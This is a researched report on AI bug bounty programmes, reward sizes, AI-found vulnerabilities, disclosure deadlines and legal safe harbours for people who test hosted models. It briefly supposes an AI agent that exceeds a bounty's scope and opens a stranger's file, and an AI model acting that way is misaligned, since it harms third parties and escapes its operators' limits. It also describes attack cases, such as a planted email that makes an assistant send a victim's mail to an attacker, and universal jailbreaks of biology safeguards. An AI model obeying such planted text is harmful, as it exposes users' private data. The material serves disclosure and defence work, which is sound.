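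### OpenAI's bounty for safety problems

OpenAI accepts much of the argument about agents with its Safety Bug Bounty. The programme covers planted text that hijacks a victim's agent, agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways to evade account bans. If an agent does something harmful that isn't on the list, the researcher has to show that the harm is plausible and material.

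According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for reports of severe, consistently reproducible problems. Reports must recommend clear steps or mitigations, so OpenAI is asking outsiders to help answer the objection that AI flaws have no discrete fix. This is difficult for people who can't see the agent's code, although they may be able to suggest an approval step or a tighter permission.

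The reward is small compared with what OpenAI pays for security flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that critical flaws in core products can now earn a base bounty of up to $30,000, or $100,000 in exceptional cases. The payout for a report about a hijacked agent could therefore depend heavily on which of OpenAI's two teams takes it.

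### Paying for biology jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic do pay for one narrow kind of jailbreak, through private programmes. They want universal jailbreaks that defeat the safeguards against helping with biological weapons or other biological threats. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden questions, so it is more useful to an attacker than one that extracts a single answer. It is also easier to judge, because the company can test every submission against the same questions.

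OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, required participants to find a single prompt that made the model answer all five biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The first to succeed would receive $25,000, and OpenAI could pay smaller sums for partial success. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing and private and doubled the reward to $50,000. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope, and OpenAI promised to tell participating researchers about later changes.

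As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak of its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against jailbreaks using a list of principles about which content to allow. Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a model protected by its current classifiers. It pays more for more detailed and accurate answers. OpenAI's programme uses different questions and grading, so the difference in rewards is little help in judging which company's safeguards are harder to defeat.

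Both companies choose the participants and make them sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers the questions, details of the classifiers and any jailbreak a participant finds, even after Anthropic has resolved it. Secrecy makes sense while a biology jailbreak still works, and the questions may be sensitive too. The case for secrecy is weaker once the company has fixed the jailbreak, though a method that no longer works on one model might still work on another.

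Anthropic (2025) said that it kept an earlier round invitation-only so that it could give timely feedback on submissions. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting, criticises disclosure routes that are open only to invited researchers or exclude important AI flaws. The restrictions also affect customers, who learn how often outsiders have defeated a safeguard only if the company publishes the result.

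Google is more relaxed about publication. Brown and Jaycox say it asks for reasonable notice before disclosure but doesn't try to control what researchers publish, a policy they sum up as "we buy bugs, not silence". But Google's public programme doesn't pay for jailbreaks. In 2024 the company planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to work out how to measure their impact and recognise duplicates.

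### How Google and Microsoft divide the reports

Google opened a dedicated AI reward programme in October 2025 that combined its rules for security flaws and abuse. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope, yet Google offers to pay for an injected prompt that unlocks a door. These positions are consistent if Google judges a report by what the attack achieves, and its rules do cover attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, or steal a model's parameters.

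SecurityWeek reports that the top reward in Google's new programme is $20,000, for altering a victim's account or data through a flagship product. Leaking sensitive data from such a product can earn $15,000. heise's *Google* puts Google's payments for AI vulnerabilities in 2025 at $890,000, including $390,000 from the new programme.

Google sends complaints about content to the feedback function inside each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) defend this in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, saying that the function records the model version and the user's context, which safety staff need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This works well for collecting many examples of a common problem, but less well for a researcher with one serious finding who wants to know that somebody has read it.

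Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data or act with that user's privileges without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click, the rating drops to important. Microsoft doesn't count extracting the system prompt, the service's standing instructions to the model, as a vulnerability. It investigates some harmful content but gives it no severity rating. To decide what to investigate, it considers how deep the model's answer goes and whether the information is already available.

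Microsoft doesn't pay bounties for content problems in Copilot, but researchers can report them through the same portal as security flaws by selecting "AI derived harm". Attacks on the model fall in the lowest award band, along with several common kinds of website flaw. A critical flaw that manipulates a model's responses can earn up to $8,000, compared with $30,000 for critical code injection. If a report qualifies for more than one award, Microsoft pays the highest, so a researcher who shows that a prompt injection also counts as information disclosure could receive up to $12,000.

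### Where four reports would go

Suppose a researcher has four findings about a company's own AI assistant. In the first, changing a file ID returns another customer's file. In the second, a planted email makes the assistant send a victim's private mail to the attacker eight times out of ten, without the victim clicking anything. In the third, she gets the assistant to insult her. In the fourth, a single method defeats the safeguards on a wide range of dangerous biology questions.

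| Finding | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft (Copilot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's file | Security bounty | AI reward programme | Copilot bounty |
| Mail sent to an attacker | Safety bounty, perhaps moved to security | AI reward programme | Copilot bounty, rated critical |
| Insults in her own chat | Out of scope | Product feedback, unpaid | "AI derived harm", unpaid |
| Universal biology jailbreak | Private biology bounty, if accepted | Product feedback, unpaid | "AI derived harm", unpaid |

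The researcher can report the file flaw as she would any other security flaw.

She should take more care with the planted email, testing it on a second account of her own, counting her attempts, and describing the result as a leak of private mail. If the attack worked only two times in ten, it would fall below OpenAI's threshold. She could still ask for an exception, since OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they have a direct path to user harm and a discrete fix. Microsoft requires the flaw to be reproducible on the latest version of the product but sets no minimum success rate.

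If the assistant belonged to an insurer that rented the model from another company, she would also have to work out where to send her report. The insurer can limit what its agent may send, while the model's developer can train the model to resist planted instructions, so both may need the report. Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on another firm's model either forward such reports or disclose which model they use, because outsiders often can't tell.

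OpenAI's bug bounty excludes jailbreaks that produce rude language or information that anyone could easily find with a search engine. Refusing to pay for rude language seems right, since it harms nobody besides the user who prompted it and the company has probably seen thousands of similar examples.

The researcher who found the biology jailbreak should apply to OpenAI's private programme before she tests or shares anything further. If she had found it in Claude, she could apply to Anthropic's. Google and Microsoft would accept the report without promising a reward, although Microsoft says it investigates biological answers that go beyond publicly available information.

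She would have worse options if the same method unlocked help with hacking. Neither biology programme would ordinarily pay for it, even though the tool Mascellino describes shows that people are willing to build a business on such jailbreaks. OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns on particular kinds of harm, and Anthropic runs targeted tests of new classifiers, but she can't count on either being open when she finds the flaw. Outside contests also offer money. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies. To get the flaw fixed in Claude, she could write to Anthropic's address for jailbreaks and other safety issues, but Anthropic doesn't promise payment for these reports.

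## What do bug bounties pay, and how has AI-assisted bug hunting changed them?

OpenAI's highest possible reward for a security flaw is about $172,000, more than three times the $50,000 it offers for a universal biology jailbreak. Few reports are likely to earn close to $172,000. An ordinary critical flaw in one of OpenAI's main products earns at most $30,000 before bonuses.

### How a company sets the reward

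The size of a bounty depends first on the bug's severity. GitHub, which hosts software projects and sells the Copilot coding assistant, pays its invited "VIP" researchers the following rates (GitHub, 2026).

| Severity | Reward |
|---|---|
| Low | $1,000 |
| Medium | $7,500 |
| High | $20,000 |
| Critical | $30,000 or more |

Because the payment steps are so large, a small disagreement about severity can change a payment by thousands of dollars. The invented file-storage flaw scored 6.5 under CVSS 3.1 and 7.1 under CVSS 4.0. If a company applied those scores directly to GitHub's rates, the researcher would earn $7,500 under version 3.1 and $20,000 under version 4.0.

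Companies usually keep some discretion over rewards. In July 2024, OpenAI took each report's initial rating from Bugcrowd's taxonomy, which assigns a standard priority to each common kind of flaw. OpenAI could then change the priority and the reward depending on how likely an attack was and how much harm it would do. It promised a detailed explanation to anyone whose report it downgraded, and it paid nothing for findings in the lowest class, "informational".

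The reward also depends on whether the flaw is in a product that Anthropic classes as core or non-core. Anthropic treats a flaw in the automated build scripts of its code repositories as non-core unless the researcher shows that it affects a core asset. The text of the rules doesn't list rewards for either class. It lists only the discretionary $100 for flaws that a third party repairs, which Anthropic may also pay for reports that lead it to document a risk.

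Anthropic also treats products in beta or research preview as non-core for the first month after release, while OpenAI pays a bonus for flaws in recent features. Anthropic may already know about many of the flaws in an unfinished product, so paying outsiders to report them could be wasteful. But if Anthropic pays less for non-core flaws, as the name suggests, a researcher who finds one during that month has a reason to delay reporting it until the month ends, though someone else may report it first. OpenAI's approach seems better for customers, who may start sending data to a new feature on the day it launches.

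### OpenAI's prices since 2023

OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, offering between $200 and $20,000. Pringle reported that awards in the first days averaged $1,287.50, with most between $200 and $300 and one of $6,500. By July 2024, OpenAI was advertising $200 to $6,500 as the normal range and $20,000 as the maximum.

In March 2025, OpenAI raised its maximum bug bounty to $100,000 for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings" and introduced temporary bonuses for particular kinds of flaw (*Security on the Path to AGI*).

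The November 2026 increase raised rewards more for ordinary reports. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The base reward for an exceptional flaw stayed at $100,000, so the rise in the maximum to $172,000 came entirely from bonuses.

Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* sets out one of OpenAI's examples. A researcher finds an exceptional flaw in ChatGPT, which starts at $100,000. The flaw is in a recent feature, so OpenAI multiplies the base by 1.30. The report is of high quality, which multiplies the reward by 1.15. The researcher is also in the highest of five loyalty tiers, which OpenAI calls "31337", hacker slang for "elite". The total in the example implies that this tier is worth another 1.15:

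$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

The same bonus multipliers would raise the $30,000 maximum for an ordinary critical flaw to $51,577.50, an increase of about 72%. But the base itself can more than triple if OpenAI classifies a flaw as exceptional.

That decision is hard to predict from outside. Punto Informatico gives a flaw that lets an attacker read users' messages as an example of an exceptional one, but also mentions that the firm Parameter Labs had earlier received only $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats. The two flaws may have differed greatly in how many chats an attacker could reach and how easily, but a researcher often can't measure that without reading other people's chats, which the rules forbid.

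OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting an award and promised to pay the difference on awards from the previous 30 days. This was fair to people who had reported promptly, and it gives researchers less reason to delay reporting a flaw if they suspect that awards will rise again.

### What the money buys

Most research on bounties covers browsers and ordinary web services. In *Hacking for Good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) used HackerOne data to estimate how researchers respond to higher rewards. They found an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, which means that doubling the reward would bring only about 7% to 15% more valid reports.

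Suppose a programme receives 100 valid reports a year and pays $1,000 for each. If it doubles the payment and receives 115, its annual bill rises from $100,000 to $230,000, so each of the 15 additional reports costs nearly $8,700. That is poor value if the additional reports resemble the first 100, but very good value if one of them stops a thief from reading every customer's files. A count of valid reports doesn't capture this difference.

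OpenAI's totals are too crude to test the estimate. Abdullahi's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* reported 209 rewarded submissions by March 2025, after nearly two years of the program. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reported a total of 409 a year later. The rate roughly doubled after OpenAI raised the maximum payout fivefold, but over the same year OpenAI also released new products and researchers got much better AI tools.

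Programmes also tend to yield fewer flaws as they age. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that each researcher could expect to discover only a limited number of flaws in any one programme. Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to move to a newly opened programme, where the easy flaws haven't been found yet. A company can respond by attracting new researchers, who notice different things, or by giving existing researchers something new to test, as OpenAI does with its bonus for recent features.

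*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* by Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) is the classic comparison of bug bounties with in-house security work. Over three years, Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in its Chrome browser, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 flaws in Firefox. These were roughly a quarter of the flaws each company patched and listed in its security advisories. Each programme cost about as much as employing one more security engineer, who would have been very unlikely to find as many flaws.

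These figures exclude the cost of the staff who read the reports, which mattered less when most reports came from people who had spent days on them. AI has also changed OpenAI's own testing. Pogorelec describes the company's "Defense Factory", in which engineers use its models to find and reproduce flaws and to test fixes. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, OpenAI said that the higher rewards were for flaws "that our testing may have missed". If its models now find most of the easy flaws, outsiders are left with harder ones, and a higher reward for each is reasonable even if the number of reports barely changes.

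Some researchers could sell a flaw instead of reporting it. In 2019 the broker Zerodium advertised up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. No bounty for a hosted service comes close to that, but flaws in hosted services are also worth less to brokers, whose customers want an attack that works on many targets for months. An attack that relies on a missing check in one company's file storage stops working for everybody once the company repairs its server, though criminals might still pay for the data it exposes.

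The research applies only partly to AI companies. The limits on what one researcher can find and the attraction of new programmes probably hold for any service. The cost per flaw is less transferable, because anyone can read most of a browser's code and run it at home, while an outsider can only send requests to a hosted model and study the replies. The studies also all predate software that can do most of the searching for a researcher.

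### False reports and the cost of reading them

The effort of writing a convincing report used to limit how many reports a company received. With a language model, someone who doesn't understand a program can produce a detailed, well-written account of a flaw that doesn't exist. If each report costs $1 to produce and a valid one earns $500, the sender makes money even if only one in 400 is valid, and the company has to check the other 399.

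The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, stopped offering rewards at the end of January 2026 for this reason. Stenberg (2026), the project's founder, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the programme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. The share of reports that proved to be real fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% from 2025.

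AI tools could be useful on the same code. In autumn 2025, Stenberg's project made about 50 fixes from a list of problems that the researcher Joshua Rogers had compiled with AI-based analysers. Rogers knew how to use the tools and how to tell a plausible finding from a silly one, skills that many of the people sending reports for money evidently lacked.

Larger numbers of valid reports can be a burden too. Munro (2026), in *AI noise and the effect it’s having on vulnerability disclosure programs*, complains of tools that find the same flaw in a thousand places and submit each as a separate report. The usual example is cross-site scripting, in which a website lets an attacker's code run in another visitor's browser. Munro argues that a company could spend $500,000 on a thousand such reports, or $10,000 to learn that it doesn't check its inputs properly. A small team dealing with so many reports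 may not get to the one that matters. The person who submitted it may then lose patience and publish the flaw, or sell it to an access broker, who trades in access to company networks.

Munro suggests that programmes exclude findings made by AI, though he works for a firm that sells security testing by people and could benefit from such a rule. The rule would be hard to enforce and would turn away good reports. His milder proposal, to make researchers combine similar findings, is close to Anthropic's practice of paying one bounty for all flaws with the same cause.

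### Proof, invitations and automated checks

Anthropic requires a working proof of concept, which shifts the work of checking a report back to the sender. This suits hosted services well. In the hypothetical file-storage example, the proof is one request and one reply, and someone reporting a flaw that doesn't exist couldn't produce the dummy file. The requirement is harder on people who find something suspicious that they can't safely demonstrate, such as a possible way to reach other customers' memory on a shared server. Under the rules, they have to stop before proving the flaw, so they don't get paid for it.

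GitHub responded by splitting its bug bounty program into a public and a private scheme, Hale (2026) reported in July in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. Researchers qualify for the private scheme with one critical-severity finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Members get higher rewards, faster replies and closer contact with GitHub's engineers. GitHub says it wants to pay for better reports rather than more of them.

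The VIP entry rule is generous to steady contributors. A researcher can qualify with either seven low-severity findings or one critical finding, although at VIP rates the seven would earn $7,000 in total and the critical one at least $30,000. But a newcomer's first serious report still arrives through the public scheme, among the low-quality reports that the change was meant to avoid. OpenAI's loyalty tiers have a weaker version of the same problem, since they pay more to people with a long record but keep everyone in one programme.

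Companies can also automate the first check. When a report includes a script, a model can run it on an isolated copy of the service and record whether the attack works, much as OpenAI's engineers already use models to reproduce flaws. This should settle the file-storage report in minutes. It will be less reliable for disputes about what the product is supposed to do, such as whether an assistant should have shared a folder that its user had once made public. A person with some authority has to decide that, and in Munro's experience junior analysts on bounty platforms often fail to recognise a severe flaw even in a good report. He recommends that companies let researchers bypass the platform when a finding deserves it, particularly if the researchers don't want money.

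### Real flaws arrive faster than repairs

Anthropic uses its Claude models to search for flaws in other people's open-source software on a large scale. Its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026), gives the totals up to 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
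| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Total reported, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, compared with 5% at curl, but the two rates measure different things. Curl's maintainers judged everything that strangers sent in. Anthropic chose which findings to send for review, serious ones first, and engaged the firms that reviewed them. The firms also counted a flaw as real if somebody had already reported it or if its maintainer was unlikely to fix it. Even so, a capable model used with a careful process finds mostly real flaws.

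Human review and patching are the slow steps. Six firms had reviewed about a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits the rate. It also says that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they haven't had the capacity to report. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws. That share will rise, because some of the reports were only days old. The 3,225 direct reports may also include false alarms that need no patch. Even so, the 680 projects have many reports left to work through, and some have very few maintainers.

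Companies that serve AI models depend on this queue being worked through. The published flaws include one in Firecracker, which cloud companies use to keep customers' workloads apart on a shared machine, and one in runc, which starts the containers that many hosted services run in. Both could let isolated software affect the host machine. Outsiders can't use a model to search a hosted service's private code in this way, so a company's own bounty program will probably see a smaller increase in real flaws than open-source projects have. But the company may still be exposed through a flaw in a component it didn't write, which nobody would think to report to it.

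### Why rediscovery shortens the safe waiting time

Coordinated disclosure protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw while the maintainer is working on a fix. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND, 2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits for flaws unknown to the software's makers, and estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year.

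If the chance of rediscovery within a year is *r*, and the risk is constant, the chance within *d* days is 1 − (1 − *r*)^(*d*/365). At RAND's rate, a flaw kept secret for 90 days has a 1.4% chance of rediscovery. If AI tools raised the yearly rate to 50%, the chance would be about 16% over 90 days and about 5.5% over 30 days, so a secrecy period that was acceptable in 2017 might not be now. Nobody has measured the present rate well enough to say which yearly rate is closer, and RAND's collection may have contained unusually hard-to-find flaws.

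*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes two serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The security firm Calif found one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported both. Both firms were friendly, but an attacker with a similar model would not have told anyone about the flaws.

Anthropic says it will cut its 90-day disclosure deadline to 30 or 45 days, depending on severity, from January 2027, mainly because it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve. If a maintainer doesn't reply, it will also aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days rather than 30. Once a patch is out, it will wait 30 days, down from 45, before releasing full technical details, to give users time to install the patch. The deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting stays at seven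 days.

Anthropic will negotiate a longer deadline for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. The new deadlines also don't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed. Zorz notes that Anthropic did not say which deadline those follow.

These deadlines cover only flaws that Anthropic reports to others. It still sets none for the reports it receives. In July 2024, by contrast, OpenAI told researchers to keep a flaw confidential until its security team allowed publication, which the team aimed to do within 90 days of receiving the report. This target gave researchers a date to ask about, though not a right to publish once it passed.

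### What maintainers object to

A shorter deadline gives attackers less time to find the flaw on their own. But if the deadline expires before there is a patch, publication reveals the flaw to every attacker at once. The policy works only if maintainers can patch faster, and the evidence on that is not encouraging. In November, Anthropic still had unpublished reports of serious flaws that were past the old 90-day deadline. It gave those maintainers 30 more days.

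The response to the PHP flaws took two months, with OpenAI and several governments helping. OpenAI drew on the experience to propose a five-stage process. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by having models look for ways around it. Organisations that protect many users, such as hosting providers, then get early warning. Governments are told next, then a wider group of distributors and operators, and after the patch is public everyone helps install it. Each stage adds people who could leak details of the flaw, and OpenAI has asked maintainers and others how long the process should take. Thirty days looks too short for a flaw of this kind, although Anthropic's exceptions might cover it.

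Volunteers' more basic complaint is that companies with enormous budgets create work for people they don't pay. In June 2025 Nick Wellnhofer, who then maintained the widely used library libxml2, said that he spent several hours a week on security reports and that this was unsustainable for an unpaid volunteer. He stopped keeping the reports secret and began to treat them like any other bug report. Later that year, developers of the video software FFmpeg objected when Google reported a flaw its AI had found in a decoder for a 1990s computer game. They wanted Google to send patches or money with its reports.

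Anthropic has accepted part of this criticism. It says shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers, and it promises to include guidance with each report and a patch or other remedy where possible. It also agrees on a pace with a project before sending a large batch of reports, and offers eligible maintainers six free months of its Claude Ultra subscription. The patches are probably the most useful measure because they directly address the slow step. But someone who knows the code still has to check that a patch fixes the vulnerability without breaking other code, and in a small project that may be one person working in the evenings.

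## What legal protection do researchers have when they test hosted models?

Anyone may download open-source code and attack their own copy, so Anthropic could search hundreds of projects for flaws without asking permission. Researchers can test an open-weight model in the same way, and any damage is limited to their own computer. To test a hosted model, however, a researcher has to open an account, accept the company's terms, and send attacks to a machine that belongs to someone else and holds other customers' data.

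A researcher who tests a hosted model could face a criminal charge or a lawsuit for unauthorized access. If the server sends her someone else's personal data, she is also holding data she has no right to. The most likely penalty is probably a closed account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes skilled researchers who fear losing their accounts, as people have at many companies, and who worry that testing will hurt their chances of working at those companies later.

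### American hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. It also carries civil penalties, according to Kaufman & Canoles' *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations*, so a company can sue as well as go to the police.

Since May 2022, the Department of Justice has instructed federal prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. Section *9-48.000* of the department's manual for prosecutors, which contains the instruction, was still in place in May 2026. It defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make that kind of product, or its users, safer.

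The policy also rules out charges based only on a breach of a public website's terms of service. Someone who jailbreaks a model through her own account has probably broken the terms, but she wouldn't face federal charges under this policy for that alone. Prosecutors can still charge someone who reads another customer's files. The policy gives the example of a user who may enter only her own account on a shared service but enters someone else's, and she can be charged even if the barrier between the accounts didn't work. The researcher with the file-storage flaw therefore has good reason to test it on two accounts of her own.

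If a company suspends a researcher and tells her unambiguously in writing that it has revoked her access, the department treats her as unauthorised from then on. Opening a new account to continue the work could therefore carry more legal risk than the jailbreak that got her suspended.

This is all guidance for federal prosecutors. It gives defendants no right they can enforce in court, and it doesn't stop state prosecutions or private lawsuits. It also covers research into a "security flaw or vulnerability", and some AI research looks for neither. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) that the wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A study of whether a model gives worse answers to people with foreign names might fall outside it, but the rule about terms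 of service should still protect the researcher from a federal charge, because the study needs only ordinary prompts from her own account.

Researchers who use AI agents to look for flaws face a newer uncertainty. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. If a researcher tells an agent to stay within a bounty's scope and the agent opens a stranger's file, a federal prosecutor would have to prove that the researcher knew the access was unauthorised. That would be hard the first time it happened, but easier if the researcher had read the agent's log and let it continue.

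Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of the ten bills, four of which are now law, makes researchers liable for anything or gives them a safe harbour. Disclose.io is concerned that developers legally required to plan for cyberattacks have another reason to make their models refuse security work, including authorised tests. Connecticut's law limits this problem by defining a cyberattack as unauthorised access.

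### The copyright exemption that AI researchers didn't get

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. If a model's safeguards count as such measures, a researcher who jailbreaks the model could violate copyright law without copying anything. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time, on the advice of the U.S. Copyright Office.

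In the rulemaking round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption from Section 1201 of the DMCA to study biases in generative AI platforms, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Copyright Office recommended against it. According to Mondaq's *Final Rule on DMCA Grants Circumvention Exemptions*, the office reasoned that the researchers' problems came mainly from other companies' control of their own platforms rather than from copyright law. *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions* (Ritti, 2024) quotes the office's view that Section 1201 is "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies".

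The Copyright Office had a point, since an exemption from the DMCA's ban on circumvention wouldn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account. But the refusal to grant an exemption doesn't settle whether a jailbreak counts as circumvention, so a cautious university lawyer may still object to the research.

An older exemption from Section 1201 covers good-faith security research, but it applies to a program on someone else's computer only if the computer's owner or operator has authorised the work. It therefore adds little for a researcher who doesn't have the company's permission. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) states that the office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for medical device repair, which it will examine afresh. Renewals would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The office has sorted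 proposals for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, and supporters have until 7 December 2026 to file their evidence.

### Belgium's rule for researchers

European Union law requires member states to make deliberate unauthorised access a crime, at least when the intruder gets past a security measure and the case isn't minor. It leaves the protection of researchers to each country. The recitals of NIS2 only encourage governments to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers and to exempt them from civil liability.

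Belgium went further in its law of 26 April 2024, which took effect that October. A researcher there may look for flaws without the owner's consent if she has no intent to harm or defraud and does no more than the test requires. She must send a short notice to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of finding a flaw, and a full report within 72 hours. She also needs the centre's agreement before she publishes, so a public body makes that decision instead of the company that had the flaw.

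Belgian law excuses only Belgian offences, so a researcher in Antwerp who tests a server in Virginia still depends on American prosecutors not to bring charges and on whatever protection the company has promised.

### What a safe-harbour clause promises

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the disclosure policies that mention AI (about 32 of 48) and in 18% of the others (about 22 of 120). This means only about a fifth of the 264 vendors in the study publish such a promise. The study checked only whether a clause existed, and the wording varies a good deal.

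In its May 2026 bounty rules, Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over research if the researcher, "in our sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. It will generally presume good faith in people who keep to its guidelines. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* advises companies against making this decision alone. It recommends that the company and the researcher try to agree on whether the research was in good faith and turn to accepted best practice if they can't, and that the company never withdraw protection afterwards. HackerOne's approach is fairer because a company may be judging someone whose findings embarrass it, but HackerOne doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute.

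The guidelines also require researchers to comply with all applicable laws at all times. Read strictly, this makes the promise circular, because it would not cover an unlawful test, yet a researcher needs it most when it is unclear whether her test was lawful.

Anthropic's clause doesn't state that the research is authorised, either. A promise not to sue only prevents a lawsuit by the company that made it, while authorisation from the computer's owner would also help against a prosecutor, because the offence depends on access being unauthorised. Anthropic's invitation to test its systems surely implies some authorisation, but a researcher might have to argue that in court.

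It also isn't clear that the safe harbour covers someone who reports a jailbreak, since the bounty rules exclude those.

In January 2026 HackerOne launched a safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies on its platform have to opt in to it, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary security research is on by default for new programmes. The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which contains the text, differs from Anthropic's clause in several ways.

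| | Anthropic's bug bounty | HackerOne's AI safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the research authorised | Not expressly | Yes |
| Covers model behaviour | Jailbreaks and harmful content are out of scope | Yes, including any "unintended outcome" |
| Waives terms of service | No express waiver | Yes, to a limited extent |
| Promises not to report the researcher | No | Yes |
| Covers bypassing technical protections | Not mentioned | Yes |
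| Helps if someone else sues | Not mentioned | The company will make the good-faith research known, if asked |

The line about technical protections gives researchers some of what they failed to get from the Copyright Office, but only for systems that the adopting company owns or controls. The waiver of terms of service makes it harder for the company to justify closing an account over approved research.

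### Whom the promise doesn't bind

No company can promise what a prosecutor will do, though its refusal to complain would probably have some influence. Anthropic also makes its promise to researchers subject to its own legal obligations, and it will reveal a researcher's name if a court orders it to.

Suppliers also decide for themselves whether to allow testing on their systems. Someone who tests Claude through Bedrock needs Amazon's permission. HackerOne's statement acknowledges that it can't authorise research on other companies' systems.

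Customers may have the strongest grievance, because they never agreed to the test. If a test exposes an insurer's letters, for example, the insurer could sue the researcher or complain to a regulator. GitHub tries to reduce this risk. Before it shares the substance of a report with an affected third party, it notifies the researcher and gets the third party's commitment not to take legal action against her. It shares her name only with her written permission. Anthropic also protects names, but its rules let it share the details of a report as needed, without getting such a commitment.

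HackerOne tells companies that a clear authorisation may also help them distinguish research from a reportable data breach under some privacy laws. A company's insurer might still want to know about the access, whatever the intruder's motives were.

### The argument over testing and publication

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre et al., February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation and that company policies often discouraged it. The paper argues that a safe harbour would increase the number, variety and independence of evaluations. When researchers need a company's invitation, the company influences which questions they ask. OpenAI, for instance, vets the members of its outside testing network and decides which of them to call on. CyberScoop reports that some members take part for as little as five to ten hours a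 year.

The companies have good reasons for some limits. The rivals that Anthropic accused of collecting Claude's reasoning through fraudulent accounts could have claimed to be doing research. A thief who tries one file ID after another leaves much the same log entries as a careless researcher, and the company can't tell them apart until somebody contacts it. Some people who make contact want money for their silence. When the Department of Justice announced its policy, it warned that calling something research is "not a free pass for those acting in bad faith", and gave extortion as an example.

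Broader protection need not extend to any of these people. Under HackerOne's statement, it may not cover withholding findings for payment, taking sensitive data, or copying a model to build a competing product. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes a proposal under which researchers would respect users' privacy and avoid disrupting the service, and companies would protect good-faith work even when it exposed them to criticism.

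The interests of researchers and companies differ most over criticism. IBM (2025) defines good-faith research much as the Justice Department does, but requires researchers to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". If a damaged reputation counts as harm to IBM, a researcher who publishes an accurate but unflattering article could lose her protection. IBM may have meant only damage to its systems, but the wording isn't limited to that.

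Anthropic's safe harbour depends on researchers following its policy, which they breach if they publish a flaw without the company's written confirmation.

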